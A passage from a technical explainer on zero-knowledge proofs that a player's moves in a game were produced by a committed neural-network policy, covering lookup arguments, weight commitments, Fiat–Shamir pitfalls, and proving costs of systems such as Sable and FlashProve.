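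In the second round, the scores are 2 for defection and 4 for cooperation. Their distances from the highest score are 2 and 0, which the table maps to 1 and 10, so the policy defects with probability 1/11. In the first round, the scores are 1 and 2, and the policy defects with probability 4/14.

Row must also prove that it used the true highest score. If it named too low a number, some distance would be negative, and the table has no entry for negative distances. Row rules out too high a number by showing that the number equals one of the scores. Sable uses the same two conditions for softmax in attention, the part of a language model that weighs earlier words against each other.

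The method Sable uses to prove that all the lookups are in the table is called LogUp. Here Row made four lookups: (1, 4), (0, 10), (2, 1) and (0, 10). Row first commits to these pairs and to the number of times it used each table entry. Column then picks a random number β and turns every pair (x, y) into the single number x + βy. If β is 40, the lookups become 60, 97, 42 and 97 modulo 101. LogUp tests whether

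1/(Z−60) + 1/(Z−97) + 1/(Z−42) + 1/(Z−97) = 2/(Z−97) + 1/(Z−60) + 1/(Z−42)

at a random value of Z. The left side has one fraction per lookup. The right side has one fraction per table entry, with the number of uses on top, and leaves out the unused entries.

Suppose Row claimed that e^(−2) gives 9 instead of 1, to make defection look more likely. The pair (2, 9) becomes 59, so the left side gets a fraction 1/(Z−59). No table entry becomes 59, so no choice of counts on the right can produce that fraction. The two sides then agree only at a few unlucky values of Z. To prove a long sum, Row adds the fractions in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, proving each level with a sumcheck.

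Sable uses one lookup table of 2^26 (about 67 million) rows for every rounding step, activation function and exponential. Proving that a number is between 0 and 2^24 takes one lookup, while the bit-by-bit method needs a commitment and an equation for each of 24 bits.

### Equations that hold only modulo p

An equation can be true modulo p and false for ordinary whole numbers. The rounding rule above has this flaw. For Y = 6, the correct result is c = 2, since 6 + 2 − 8 = 0. But c = 27 also passes, because 6 + 2 − 108 = −100, which is 1 modulo 101. If cooperation's score is 4, Row could claim that defection's score is 27 instead of 2, defect, and give a proof that Column accepts. The proof passes because the equations allow both answers, not because a random check happened to miss the error.

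A second lookup fixes this by restricting c to a range, such as −10 to 10. Then 4c stays between −40 and 40, and Y + 2 − 4c stays too close to 0 to wrap around the prime.

Some systems avoid the problem by using primes of around 250 bits, which are larger than any number the network produces but make arithmetic slower. Sable's prime is close to 2^31, while a dot product in its models can reach 2^29 and the sum in a softmax can reach 2^30. Solberg therefore attaches bounds to every equation and proves that, within these bounds, each equation holds modulo p if and only if it holds for ordinary whole numbers. He also proves that each step has exactly one valid result, so values that satisfy all the equations and bounds must be the network's true calculation. Both results assume that the committed weights lie between −127 and 127. Anyone can check that for a public model, but a player with hidden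 weights would have to prove it, and Solberg has not built that proof.

One of Solberg's examples shows how easy it is to miss a case. Before some of its large matrix products, the network rescales a row of numbers according to the sum of their squares. Row multiplies or divides the sum by a power of two to bring it into the range from 2^14 to 2^16, then looks up its square root. If the sum is 130,050, Row should divide it by 4. But 130,050 × 2^14 equals p + 32,767, which is 32,767 modulo p and so also in range. Row could therefore pretend that it had scaled up a tiny sum of about 2. The network would then divide by the wrong square root, making the rescaled numbers about 255 times too large. Sable prevents this by allowing Row to scale up only sums below 2^16. Solberg also reports that a random search during development found forged values for another step, before he added the bound that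 now rules them out.

### Tying the weights to the commitment

The sumcheck ended with Row's claim that W(4, 2) = 11. Row could satisfy Column with any weights that give 11, so it still has to show that the weights it used are the ones committed to in C, the value it registered before the game.

The obvious method is to recompute C inside the proof. If C is a salted hash, Row adds equations that describe the hash function and proves that the weights it used hash to C. This takes a lot of computation because a hash function is designed to have no structure that a prover could exploit. It scrambles each block in many rounds, and Row has to prove every round for every block. Ordinary hash functions such as SHA-256 also work on single bits, which are awkward to express as field equations. Row has to repeat this work for each proof, although the weights never change.

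In Solberg's system, proving one step of the hash function BLAKE3, which covers 64 bytes, takes 2.8 microseconds. At that rate, proving the hash of 33 billion one-byte weights would take about 24 minutes, while Sable takes about a minute and a half to prove the model's computation on a 4,096-token text.

*Artemis* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) measured the time and memory needed for rehashing with Poseidon, a hash function designed for use inside proofs, on seven networks with between 8,100 and 81 million weights. With one common kind of proof system, rehashing made proving 3.3 to 17.1 times slower than without checking the commitment. Proving VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million weights, took 633 GB of memory instead of 84 GB. The proof for GPT-2, the largest of the seven, didn't fit into 4,096 GB.

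Row can avoid rehashing by registering a polynomial commitment instead. This kind of commitment fixes a polynomial and lets Row prove that polynomial's value at any point. Most modern proof systems already use one internally. If C is a polynomial commitment to Row's weights, Row can prove W(4, 2) = 11 directly from C.

In Sable, Row commits to a list of n weights by treating them as the coefficients of a polynomial and computing its value at 2n points. It then arranges the values in a tree of hashes, in which each hash covers the two below it, so the hashes near the top fix all the values. If Row changes even one weight, more than half of the 2n values change, because two different polynomials of degree below n agree at fewer than n points. Column can therefore catch a substitution by checking a small number of random positions (153 in Sable). Row computes the tree once, before the game,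 and does not have to prove any of that hashing.

The disadvantage is that C works with only one proof system. If a faster one appears, Row may need a new commitment, and Column would want evidence that the new one contains the same policy. The commitment must also keep the weights hidden after many proofs. In Sable, each proof reveals values at new positions, and about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct the weights. FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg describes, hides the weights, but each commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs.

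A linking proof shows that C and the proof system's internal commitment contain the same weights, so the two can stay separate. The LegoSNARK approach led to several such constructions. Lunar, a 2021 design, needs a separate proof for each unbroken run of weights inside the larger proof. zkML software arranges a neural network's weights for speed, which leaves them scattered. For MobileNet, a small image classifier, Lunar needed 20 proofs to line the weights up and another 20 to link them.

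Artemis replaces these with one comparison. The example's four weights, 1, 2, 1 and 3, are the coefficients of the polynomial 1 + 2s + s² + 3s³. After Row has committed to the weights inside the proof, Column picks a random s, say 10. The polynomial's value is then 3,121, which is 91 modulo 101. Row proves that the weights in C and the weights used in the proof both give 91. If Row had used 1, 2, 1 and 2 in the proof, those weights would have given 0. In a large field, two different lists of weights almost never give the same value. Computing the value takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, because 1 + 2s + s² + 3s³ can be written as 1 + s(2 + s(1 + 3s)).

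The value 91 would reveal something about the weights, so Row hides it by adding a secret random number, called a mask. A dishonest Row could choose the mask to cancel the difference between two lists of weights. To prevent this, Column waits until Row has committed to the mask, then picks another random number, which multiplies the weights. Lycklama and colleagues point out that VerITAS, an earlier system for verifying edited images, skipped this kind of protection, so each of its proofs revealed values of the committed polynomial. Adding a fixed amount of randomness at the start would not have fixed this, because nobody knows in advance how many proofs will use the same commitment. A player that proves thousands of moves also uses one commitment for an unknown number of proofs.

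In the tests, proving with Artemis took 1.01 to 1.15 times as long as proving with no check, while rehashing took 3.3 to 17.1 times as long in the same kind of proof system. For VGG-16, the slowdown was 1.1 times with Artemis, compared with 11.5 times with existing methods. That kind of system needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public numbers from a secret and must then destroy the secret, since anyone who kept it could forge proofs. Players who don't want to trust a third party may prefer a version without a trusted setup, for which proving with Artemis takes 1.03 to 1.45 times as long as with no check. The largest model tested had 81 million weights, so the tests don't establish the slowdown for a model with billions. But Artemis does so little work per weight that it should still be much faster than rehashing.

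So for a large network, Row should register a hiding polynomial commitment as C rather than a salted hash, even though the hash is easier to explain.

### Replacing Column's choices with a hash

Column made several random choices in these checks. A real proof has far more. Sable makes about 510,000 for a 4,096-token text. The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces each choice with a hash of everything Row has sent so far. In the sumcheck example, Row hashes C, X and Y to get u and v, then hashes those values together with g to get T. Column recomputes the hashes when it checks the finished proof.

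Row must choose g before it learns T. If the software left g out when it computed T, Row would know that T was 4 before choosing g. With its false Y, Row would need g(0) + g(1) = 9 and g(4) = 11, and the polynomial 18 − 27T satisfies both modulo 101. Column would then accept the forged score. Auditors have found mistakes of this kind in real verifiers.

The transform also lets Row retry in private. Column would see a failed attempt if it made the choices itself, but with a hash, Row can change its message slightly, compute the new choices and repeat until it gets lucky. In the small example, this would take about 50 attempts. Solberg therefore states Sable's soundness per hash computation. A prover that computes Q hashes succeeds with probability at most about Q × 2^−103, which is about one in ten trillion for 2^60 hashes. Part of this margin comes from a puzzle that Row has to solve again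 for each attempt at the final spot checks, using about 2^30 hashes each time.

### When the prover chooses the computation

Solberg's bound, like most security proofs for Fiat–Shamir, treats the hash as a perfectly random function. A real hash function is a short program, and a computation that Row designs can contain that program. Cryptographers have long known of artificial protocols, designed to fail, that are secure with a random function but insecure with every real hash. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed in 2025 that a natural family of protocols, based on sumcheck and used in practice, has the same problem. Whichever hash function the protocol uses, a prover can produce a proof of a false result that the verifier accepts, for certain specially designed computations.

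*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extends the attack to systems in which the prover supplies a program and software turns it into equations. The attack works on variants of two proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, and wherever a cheating prover can prepare a proof that will be accepted before the protocol has fixed the exact statement.

Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) accepted that the result rules out a general proof that Fiat–Shamir is secure, but called the affected situations "still highly contrived". That is fairly reassuring for a company that proves the output of a standard model, because the computation is public and nobody designed it to break the proof. It is less reassuring in a game, where Row chooses its own policy in secret and would gain by designing one that lets it prove a move the policy did not make.

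Protocol designers can limit what Row can choose. Fenzi proves that his attack fails if the software computes the first hash from the finished equations instead of from the program that generated them. The system is then as secure as the underlying protocol, which may itself be vulnerable. Solberg's rules for Sable restrict the prover further. The hash covers a description of the network's structure and all lookup tables, and this description must come from a public register, never from the prover. Under the same rule, Row would choose only its weights. That leaves much less opportunity for an attack, but one might still be possible, because a large enough network can be given weights that make it compute a hash function.

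Column can avoid the problem by making the random choices itself, as in the sumcheck example. Row would then have to stay online and answer a very large number of challenges for each move. The result would also convince only Column, since an outsider reading the record can't tell whether the two players agreed on the choices beforehand.

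## What does a proof cost?

Row needs computing time to commit to its weights before the game and to prove each move. It also has to send each proof to Column, who needs time to check it. In November 2026, a single graphics processor (GPU) could prove in about a minute that a token came from a language model with 400 billion weights, without revealing the weights. The proof was 19 MB long, and an ordinary processor took about 20 seconds to check it. For a policy of a few bits, such as tit-for-tat, all of this takes a fraction of a second.

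### From thousands of times slower to less than a hundred

zkLLM, which appeared in 2024, combines sumcheck and a lookup argument with a special protocol for attention. Solberg cites its largest test, on Llama-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). On one A100 GPU, zkLLM took 986 seconds to commit to the model and 803 seconds to prove a run over 2,048 tokens. Its proofs are short. For the smaller Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a proving time of 388 seconds, a proof of 183 kB and a checking time of 2.4 seconds.

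In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best zero-knowledge proofs of language models as "thousands of times slower" than running the model, citing zkLLM. Two systems published that November, Anthropic's FlashProve and Solberg's Sable, reduced the proving overhead to less than a factor of 100. The table compares them with zkLLM and with the system for smaller models that Qu, Sun and colleagues built in *zkGPT*.

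| System | Model and text | Hardware | One-time commitment | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B, 2,048 tokens | A100 | 986 s | 803 s | 183 kB (7B model) | 2.4 s (7B model) | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 16-core CPU | – | 21.8 s | – | – | Yes |
| FlashProve (Nov. 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | H100 and 24 CPU cores | 2,324 s | 223 s for all 24 | 18.8 MB per text | 17 s on 24 threads | Yes |
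| Sable (Nov. 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | Not in the proving time | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 18.8 s on one core | No |
| Sable (Nov. 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | RTX PRO 6000 | Not in the proving time | 398 s | 362 MB | 40.2 s on one core | No |

### FlashProve

FlashProve is the closest of these systems to what a player with a large secret policy needs. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it as a research prototype. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400.7 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, which means its layers contain many alternative sub-networks and only a few of them run for each token. Each token therefore uses only about 16 billion parameters. FlashProve works on an integer version of the model with 4-bit weights.

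FlashProve's commitment is a tree of hashes, like Sable's. Solberg lists two differences that affect the resources a proof needs. FlashProve works in a 64-bit field, while Sable's numbers fit into 31 bits, and FlashProve adds the randomness that keeps the weights secret.

FlashProve is most efficient when it handles 24 texts at once, each a window of 1,024 tokens. It then processes 24,576 tokens in 223 seconds, or about 110 tokens per second, the speed that Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports. This speed counts the tokens that the model reads. By default, each proof confirms only one output token, the one with the highest score after the window, so FlashProve produces one proven move every 9.3 seconds on average.

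Checking more of the output adds almost no proving time. When a language model processes a finished text, it computes scores for the next token at every position, so the proof already covers those scores. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers also tried checking every token of a reply and measured no difference in speed. That option uses a looser test than requiring each token to have the highest score. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, also set out to prove every token a model generates.

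Column downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and an 18.8 MB proof for each request. A fast verifier written in C++ checks the proof in 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The formal soundness proof applies to a slow verifier that the team wrote in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof.

Committing to the model takes 39 minutes. Help Net Security reports that one commitment can serve roughly 16 million requests, which follows from the limit of 688,127 batches of 24 requests each. If a player proves its moves one at a time and each counts as a batch, the commitment covers only 688,127 moves. Spread over that many moves, the 39 minutes adds 3.4 milliseconds to each.

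Anthropic compared FlashProve with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. For the same texts, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM across all runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

The factor of 72 to 94 compares proving with reading a prompt, which is much faster than writing because a GPU can read thousands of tokens in parallel but has to write them one after another. Solberg's software for running Qwen2.5-32B, for example, reads 4,096 tokens in 1.3 seconds and then needs 37 milliseconds for each token it writes, over 100 times as long per token. Proving takes about as long for a token the model reads as for one it writes, so the overhead is much lower for a model that writes long replies. The factor of 72 to 94 is realistic for a player that reads a long history and answers with a single move.

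Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of FlashProve with VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when its batches are full.

### Sable

Most of Sable's time goes into intermediate values that ordinary inference discards as soon as it has used them. The prover has to commit to these values and prove all the lookups. For one 4,096-token text and the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts 83 billion committed values (excluding the weights) and 108 billion lookups, or about 20 million values and 26 million lookups per token.

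No GPU can hold that many values at once. Sable therefore goes through the model twice and keeps only one layer's intermediate values in memory at a time. The first pass commits to the values. The second runs from the output to the input, as the chain of sumchecks requires, and recomputes values that the prover would otherwise have to store.

Proving time depends on how the tokens are divided into texts. Sable takes 253 seconds for four texts of 4,096 tokens in one proof, and 398 seconds for a single text of 16,384. The total number of tokens is the same, but attention compares each token with all the earlier ones in its text, so the long text contains about four times as many pairs. For each pair, the prover commits one value and does one lookup. Proving the four texts together takes only 2.7 times as long as proving one of them alone, because they share the work on the weights and the lookup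 table.

Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same integer model with Solberg's own software. It takes about 90 times as long as running a standard 8-bit version of the model in SGLang, another program for running language models, which is close to FlashProve's factor. Sable's lowest overhead is a factor of 17, for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts with 30.5 billion parameters. This factor is low mainly because the software writes that model's replies slowly, which lengthens the running time that proving is compared with. For reading alone, the factor is 41.

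At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents and one for 16,384 tokens costs 28 cents. These prices exclude two one-time steps: committing to the weights and compiling the software on a new machine (about 24 minutes).

Playing the integer model's moves takes Row little extra computing time. For a single request, Solberg's software generates tokens slightly faster than the 8-bit version in SGLang, and for 32 requests at once it reaches 79% of that version's speed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove replies from ordinary floating-point models, which would make the integer model unnecessary.

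Sable suits only public policies, so Column could instead run the policy itself in about two seconds on a similar GPU. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core, so the proof mainly helps a Column that has no such GPU. Solberg expects checking to drop to a few seconds, since most of the 19 seconds is spent running Python code and only 1.3 seconds running the compiled part of the verifier. For a player with a secret policy, Sable is useful mainly for showing how fast the underlying methods have become.

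### Cost per parameter and token

Solberg compares the systems by dividing the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. For zkLLM this gives

803 s / (13.0 billion × 2,048) = 30.2 picoseconds,

where a picosecond is a trillionth of a second. For a mixture of experts, he counts only the parameters that each token uses.

| System and model | Picoseconds per parameter and token |
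|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-13B | 30.2 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48 to 0.75 |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3.36 to 6.27 |

By this measure, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM on models that use all their parameters for every token. Part of the gain comes from the hardware, because Sable's GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100 and runs them at a higher clock speed. Adjusting for the number of cores alone would reduce the speedup to between 11 and 18 times.

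The systems also prove different statements. zkLLM hides the weights, but it approximates functions such as softmax without fixing exactly how the model rounds. Sable fixes every rounding step but hides nothing. FlashProve fixes the rounding and hides the weights, but at 1,024 tokens it does little of the attention work that takes up about half of Sable's computation at 16,384 tokens. Still, FlashProve needs no more computation per active parameter than Sable, so a proof can evidently hide the weights without needing much more computation.

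Counting only active parameters also makes the figures much higher. Sable commits to all 30.5 billion parameters of Qwen3-30B-A3B, although each token uses only 3.3 billion. Counting all parameters would lower Sable's figures for this model to between 0.36 and 0.68 picoseconds, and FlashProve's to 0.02.

A company called Attestable claims similar speeds. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes the company's figure of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, with a text of 16,000 tokens. That is about 0.6 picoseconds per parameter per token. Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha, and by 12 August it had released nothing that would let outsiders repeat them or check whether its method is sound. In November, Infobae reported that Attestable's code was still unpublished.

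### Smaller policies

A policy for a simple game doesn't need billions of weights. noze cites a 2025 system that proves one run of the image classifier VGG-16 in 2.2 seconds on a single processor core. It needs 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. A network that takes a board position as input can have much the same structure as VGG-16, so proving 100 moves might take under four minutes without a GPU.

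GPT-2 is small for a language model, with 124 million parameters. zkGPT proves one run of it in 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor, and Qu and Sun's team measured 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. At 21.8 seconds per move, 100 moves would take 36 minutes. FlashProve, running on an H100, proves 100 moves in less than half that time for a model with 130 times as many active parameters. For small networks, the choice of proof system and hardware can affect proving time more than the size of the policy does.

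Making the network smaller speeds up proving less and less, because each layer takes some time however few weights it has. In Sable, each layer of Qwen2.5-32B involves about 3,800 rounds of sumcheck that are too small to keep the GPU busy. Each of these rounds takes 12 to 18 microseconds whatever its size, mostly spent hashing to compute the next challenge. Over 64 layers, this adds up to 3 or 4 seconds. A 12-layer network of the same design would need more than half a second for such rounds even if it had hardly any weights.

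Proofs take the least computation for policies that need no general-purpose proof system. For tit-for-tat, stored as five committed bits, Row computes one power modulo q for each move proof and Column computes two, which a phone can do almost instantly.

A player could combine the two extremes by using a small committed network to choose the moves and a large language model to write the messages. The player would then prove only the small network's computation, so Column would know that the moves follow a fixed policy but would have no such guarantee about the messages.

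### A game of a hundred rounds

Suppose Row's policy is the integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, every move is a single token and the history fills the window of 1,024 tokens each time. With full batches, FlashProve needs

223 s / 24 = 9.3 GPU-seconds

per move. For 100 moves, this comes to 929 seconds, or about 15.5 minutes, and the proofs take up 1.9 GB. A hundred moves make four full batches with four moves left over, so the actual time would be slightly longer.

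At the $2.50 per hour that Solberg assumes for his GPU, 929 seconds of GPU time cost about 65 cents. An H100 may cost more, but a move proof should cost a few cents at most. Making the proofs is worthwhile only if Row gains more from mutual cooperation than the proofs cost, which excludes very small transactions but little else.

Column needs 28 minutes to check the 100 proofs one after another on 24 threads, almost twice as long as Row took to make them. If its computer has enough memory, Column can instead check 24 proofs at once, with one thread each, and finish in under two minutes.

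The 15.5 minutes measure throughput, not how long Column waits for any one proof. In a single game, Row must play 24 rounds to fill a batch of 24 moves. The proof of its first move then takes another 223 seconds, and Row could depart from its policy throughout that time. Row can fill batches sooner only if it plays many games at once.

If Column wants to see each proof before it makes its next move, Row has to prove the moves one at a time. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different way to check language models, cites 58.8 seconds for FlashProve to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. Checking adds 17 seconds, so each round takes at least 76 seconds and the whole game takes more than two hours. Row's GPU is busy for 98 minutes of that, over six times as long as when it proves moves in full batches.

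A delay of 76 seconds is harmless in a negotiation with one offer per day. Programs that trade several times a second can't wait that long, so they would have to make each move before proving that it came from the committed policy.

A single proof at the end of the game could take much less computation than 100 separate proofs, one for each round. Suppose each round adds ten tokens to the record, for the moves and some short messages. The histories then contain 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000 tokens, so separate proofs have to cover 50,500 tokens in total. The finished record has only 1,000 tokens, and one run of the model over it gives the policy's choice at every point, because the model's score for a token depends only on what came before. With FlashProve, the single proof would be 19 MB and take about a minute to produce.

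Neither FlashProve nor Sable does this yet. Both check a reply that follows a prompt, whereas in a game the other player's moves come between Row's. A version for games would have to specify which tokens are Row's moves and apply the strict test to each of them. Row could also send such a proof every ten rounds, so Column wouldn't have to wait until the end to find out about a violation.

### Memory, long histories and large proofs

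More computing time doesn't help if a proof exceeds the available memory. Sable uses 37 GiB of GPU memory and 101 GiB of ordinary memory for a text of 4,096 tokens, and 72 GiB and 175 GiB respectively for one of 16,384. When Solberg tried a text of 32,000 tokens, or eight of 4,096 in one proof, the GPU's 96 GB was not enough. FlashProve runs on a GPU with 80 GB because it loads the weights one layer at a time, but it needs about 260 GB of ordinary memory according to Solberg, or 290 GB according to Help Net Security.

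FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is fewer than a thousand English words, so players who exchange messages in ordinary language would reach it after a few rounds. Row could commit to a policy that reads only the most recent 1,024 tokens, but that policy couldn't respond to an earlier defection.

Sable handles 16 times as much text, but the work of proving grows faster than the length of the text. At 16,384 tokens, attention makes up about half of that work. Doubling the length would roughly quadruple the attention work and double the rest, so a proof would take three times as long, or about 20 minutes, on a GPU with enough memory.

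Proof size is a consequence of the type of commitment. A Sable proof has to contain the committed values at all 153 positions that Column checks. The values are arranged in about 32,600 columns, and at each position the proof includes four numbers from every column, at four bytes per number:

153 × 4 × 32,600 × 4 bytes = 80 million bytes.

This accounts for more than half of the 141 MB. The rest consists of the sumcheck messages and the hashes that connect these values to the commitment. zkLLM's proofs are several hundred times smaller because it uses a commitment based on elliptic curves. This kind of commitment can prove a polynomial's value with a very short message, but the prover has to work in a field with much larger numbers.

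A prover can also replace a large proof with a smaller one. In this technique, called recursion, Row runs the verifier on the large proof and proves that the verifier accepted. Column receives only this second proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursion to a version of the DeepSeek language model and obtains constant-size proofs.

The computation needed for recursion depends on how much work the verifier does. Solberg reduced the hashing in Sable's verifier from 17.8 million steps to 4.2 million for a 4,096-token text. At the speed he measured for large blocks of hashes, proving those 4.2 million steps would take 5.5 seconds. He estimates that the first recursive layer would take about a tenth as much work as the main proof. So far he has built only the hashing part, not the verifier's field arithmetic or the outer layers that would hide the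 weights.

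## Is the policy that is proved the policy that is played?

A move proof covers the integer model that Row committed to. If Row instead plays moves from the floating-point network it trained, some will differ from the integer model's. Row then has no valid proof for those moves, even though it chose them honestly, and Column can't tell this from cheating.

### Why the same network can give two answers

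A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so most additions involve rounding, and the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding 0.004 three more times still leaves 1.00. But adding the four small terms together first gives 0.016, and 1.00 + 0.016 rounds to 1.02. If this sum is the score for cooperating, and the score for defecting is 1.01, the order of the additions determines the move.

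*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) traces what determines the order in which a GPU adds terms. The chip fixes the order within small groups of terms. Above that level, the software chooses the order, based partly on the size of the matrices, which depends on how many requests the GPU handles at once. Results were identical to the last bit, even on different physical cards, when the chip model, software, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size were the same. The only exceptions came from routines for some integer-compressed models, which add partial sums in whatever order they finish.

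A floating-point network is therefore usually a fixed function, but its output depends on more than the history. When two moves are nearly tied, Row's choice could change because its server is playing more games at that moment. The commitment C doesn't fix any of these other factors. An exact proof of the floating-point calculation would have to reproduce the order of every sum and the chip's own approximations of exponentials and square roots.

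Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original prefer different tokens at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the two models chose different moves for Row at the lower rate, independently in each round, Row would have less than a one in a thousand chance of being able to prove all of a hundred moves. Real moves may differ less often, because a small rounding error changes the choice only when the top options have similar scores, and a policy may strongly prefer one move.

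Ticong describes a test of 192 stored replies generated by ordinary floating-point software. Every reply contained at least one token that wasn't the integer model's first choice. The researchers scored these replies but did not make full proofs. The result shows that the two kinds of arithmetic are incompatible, but it is not evidence that anyone substituted another model.

This is why FlashProve also offers the looser test, which accepts some tokens that the integer model doesn't rank first. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a user who worries that a routing service has secretly switched models to save money. The looser test may be enough for that user, since a different model will probably exceed the limits somewhere in a long reply. But it is a poor test of a single move in a game, because when cooperation and defection have nearly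 the same score, both pass, and Row can play either one with a valid proof.

### Playing the integer model

If Row plays the integer model itself, every move has a proof, and Column has no reason to care what the original network would have done. If the integer model plays worse than the original network, Row bears the loss.

Solberg compared Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with the original on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The two models had the same first choice of token at 86.3% of positions, and the integer model's perplexity was 8.3% higher. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between. A standard 8-bit floating-point version raised perplexity by only 0.7%, so most of the increase comes from Sable's integer arithmetic rather than from using 8-bit numbers.

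About a third of the gap comes from storing two of the quantities used in attention, the queries and keys, in 8 bits. Using more bits would remove that third, but Solberg estimates that it would add 30 to 68% to the proving time. He hasn't found what causes the rest. On two newer models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, he removed 23% and 53% of the gap by dividing the available precision better between queries and keys, which adds no work to the proof.

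A model that predicts Wikipedia less well may still answer questions with similar accuracy. On both Qwen3 models, the integer version scored within 1.6 percentage points of the original on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmark. Its mismatch rates are lower than Sable's, but they were measured on a different model, so they don't show that its arithmetic is more accurate.

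Rounding also changed how Qwen3-32B answered questions, and most of the accuracy it lost on GSM8K came from that change. The integer version began 527 of its 1,319 answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. It got 89.2% of the step-by-step answers right, compared with 94.2% of the direct ones. A network that reliably cooperates in floating point might cooperate at a different rate after rounding, so Row should test the integer version before committing to it.

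An integer model can also fail to give an answer for some inputs because an intermediate value leaves its permitted range. In an early version of Sable's models, seven possible first tokens caused this failure in Qwen3-32B and two caused it in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Solberg fixed these cases by adding a rule that limits those values, and his test results did not change. He then checked 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 sequences of 4,096 tokens designed to cause failures, and found none.

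That doesn't rule out failing inputs. Someone who knows the weights could search for one, and in a game Column writes part of the history. Column could therefore use a failing input to put Row in a position where no valid proof exists. Row could also use one as an excuse, which Column couldn't check because Row's policy is secret. The players can handle both cases by agreeing beforehand on a default move for such histories and requiring a proof that the failure really occurred.

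### Proving samples of the original computation

FlashProve-Next takes the opposite approach and leaves the floating-point model as it is. Song, an independent researcher, published it in November 2026, without peer review. In terms of the game, it works like this:

1. Before the game, Row commits to its actual weights and number formats, and to a limit on the rounding error of each kind of operation on its hardware.
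2. During play, the network runs as usual while software records the inputs and outputs of each block, such as one matrix multiplication.
3. Row commits to the record, and a hash of that commitment selects some of the blocks at random.
4. For each selected block, Row proves that the recorded output is close enough to the exact result for the recorded inputs.

Each check starts from the recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up from one block to the next. Song's tolerance is wide in blocks where large terms cancel and narrow elsewhere. With rounding to three significant digits, for example, 500 + 0.4 − 500 gives 0 instead of 0.4, an error as large as the correct result. A fixed percentage tolerance would either reject that honest calculation or be loose enough to accept false ones in other blocks.

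Honest moves therefore have proofs as long as the hardware stays within the limits. In tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest blocks and rows failed. But Song found a configuration in which the hardware exceeded the assumed limits. An honest player with such hardware would lose valid proofs, although a cheating player would gain nothing.

#### How many samples are enough?

The blocks form two pools, one for the tokens the network reads and one for the tokens it writes. A third pool contains the choice of each written token. By default, the guarantee covers any violation that affects at least half of a pool, measured by amount of computation in the first two pools and by number of tokens in the third. If half of a pool is false, each random sample misses the false half with probability 1/2, so 105 samples all miss it with probability 2^−105.

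Since a hash makes the selection, a prover can retry in private. Song allows for 2^64 attempts, and the chance that any of them succeeds is at most

2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41.

The target for the whole system is 2^−40. Sampling uses half of this allowance, which leaves the other half for everything else that could go wrong. With 104 samples per pool, sampling alone would use the whole allowance.

For a threshold σ, the number of samples k must satisfy (1 − σ)^k ≤ 2^−105. A lower threshold needs many more samples, and proving cost rises almost in proportion:

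| Threshold | Samples per pool | Total samples | Proving cost relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The guarantee does not rule out violations below the threshold, so a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still satisfy the statement that the proof establishes. In practice the samples would expose a violation that large, because one false block among them makes the proof fail. A single attempt succeeds about one time in 64,000 when 10% of a pool is false, and about one time in three when 1% is false.

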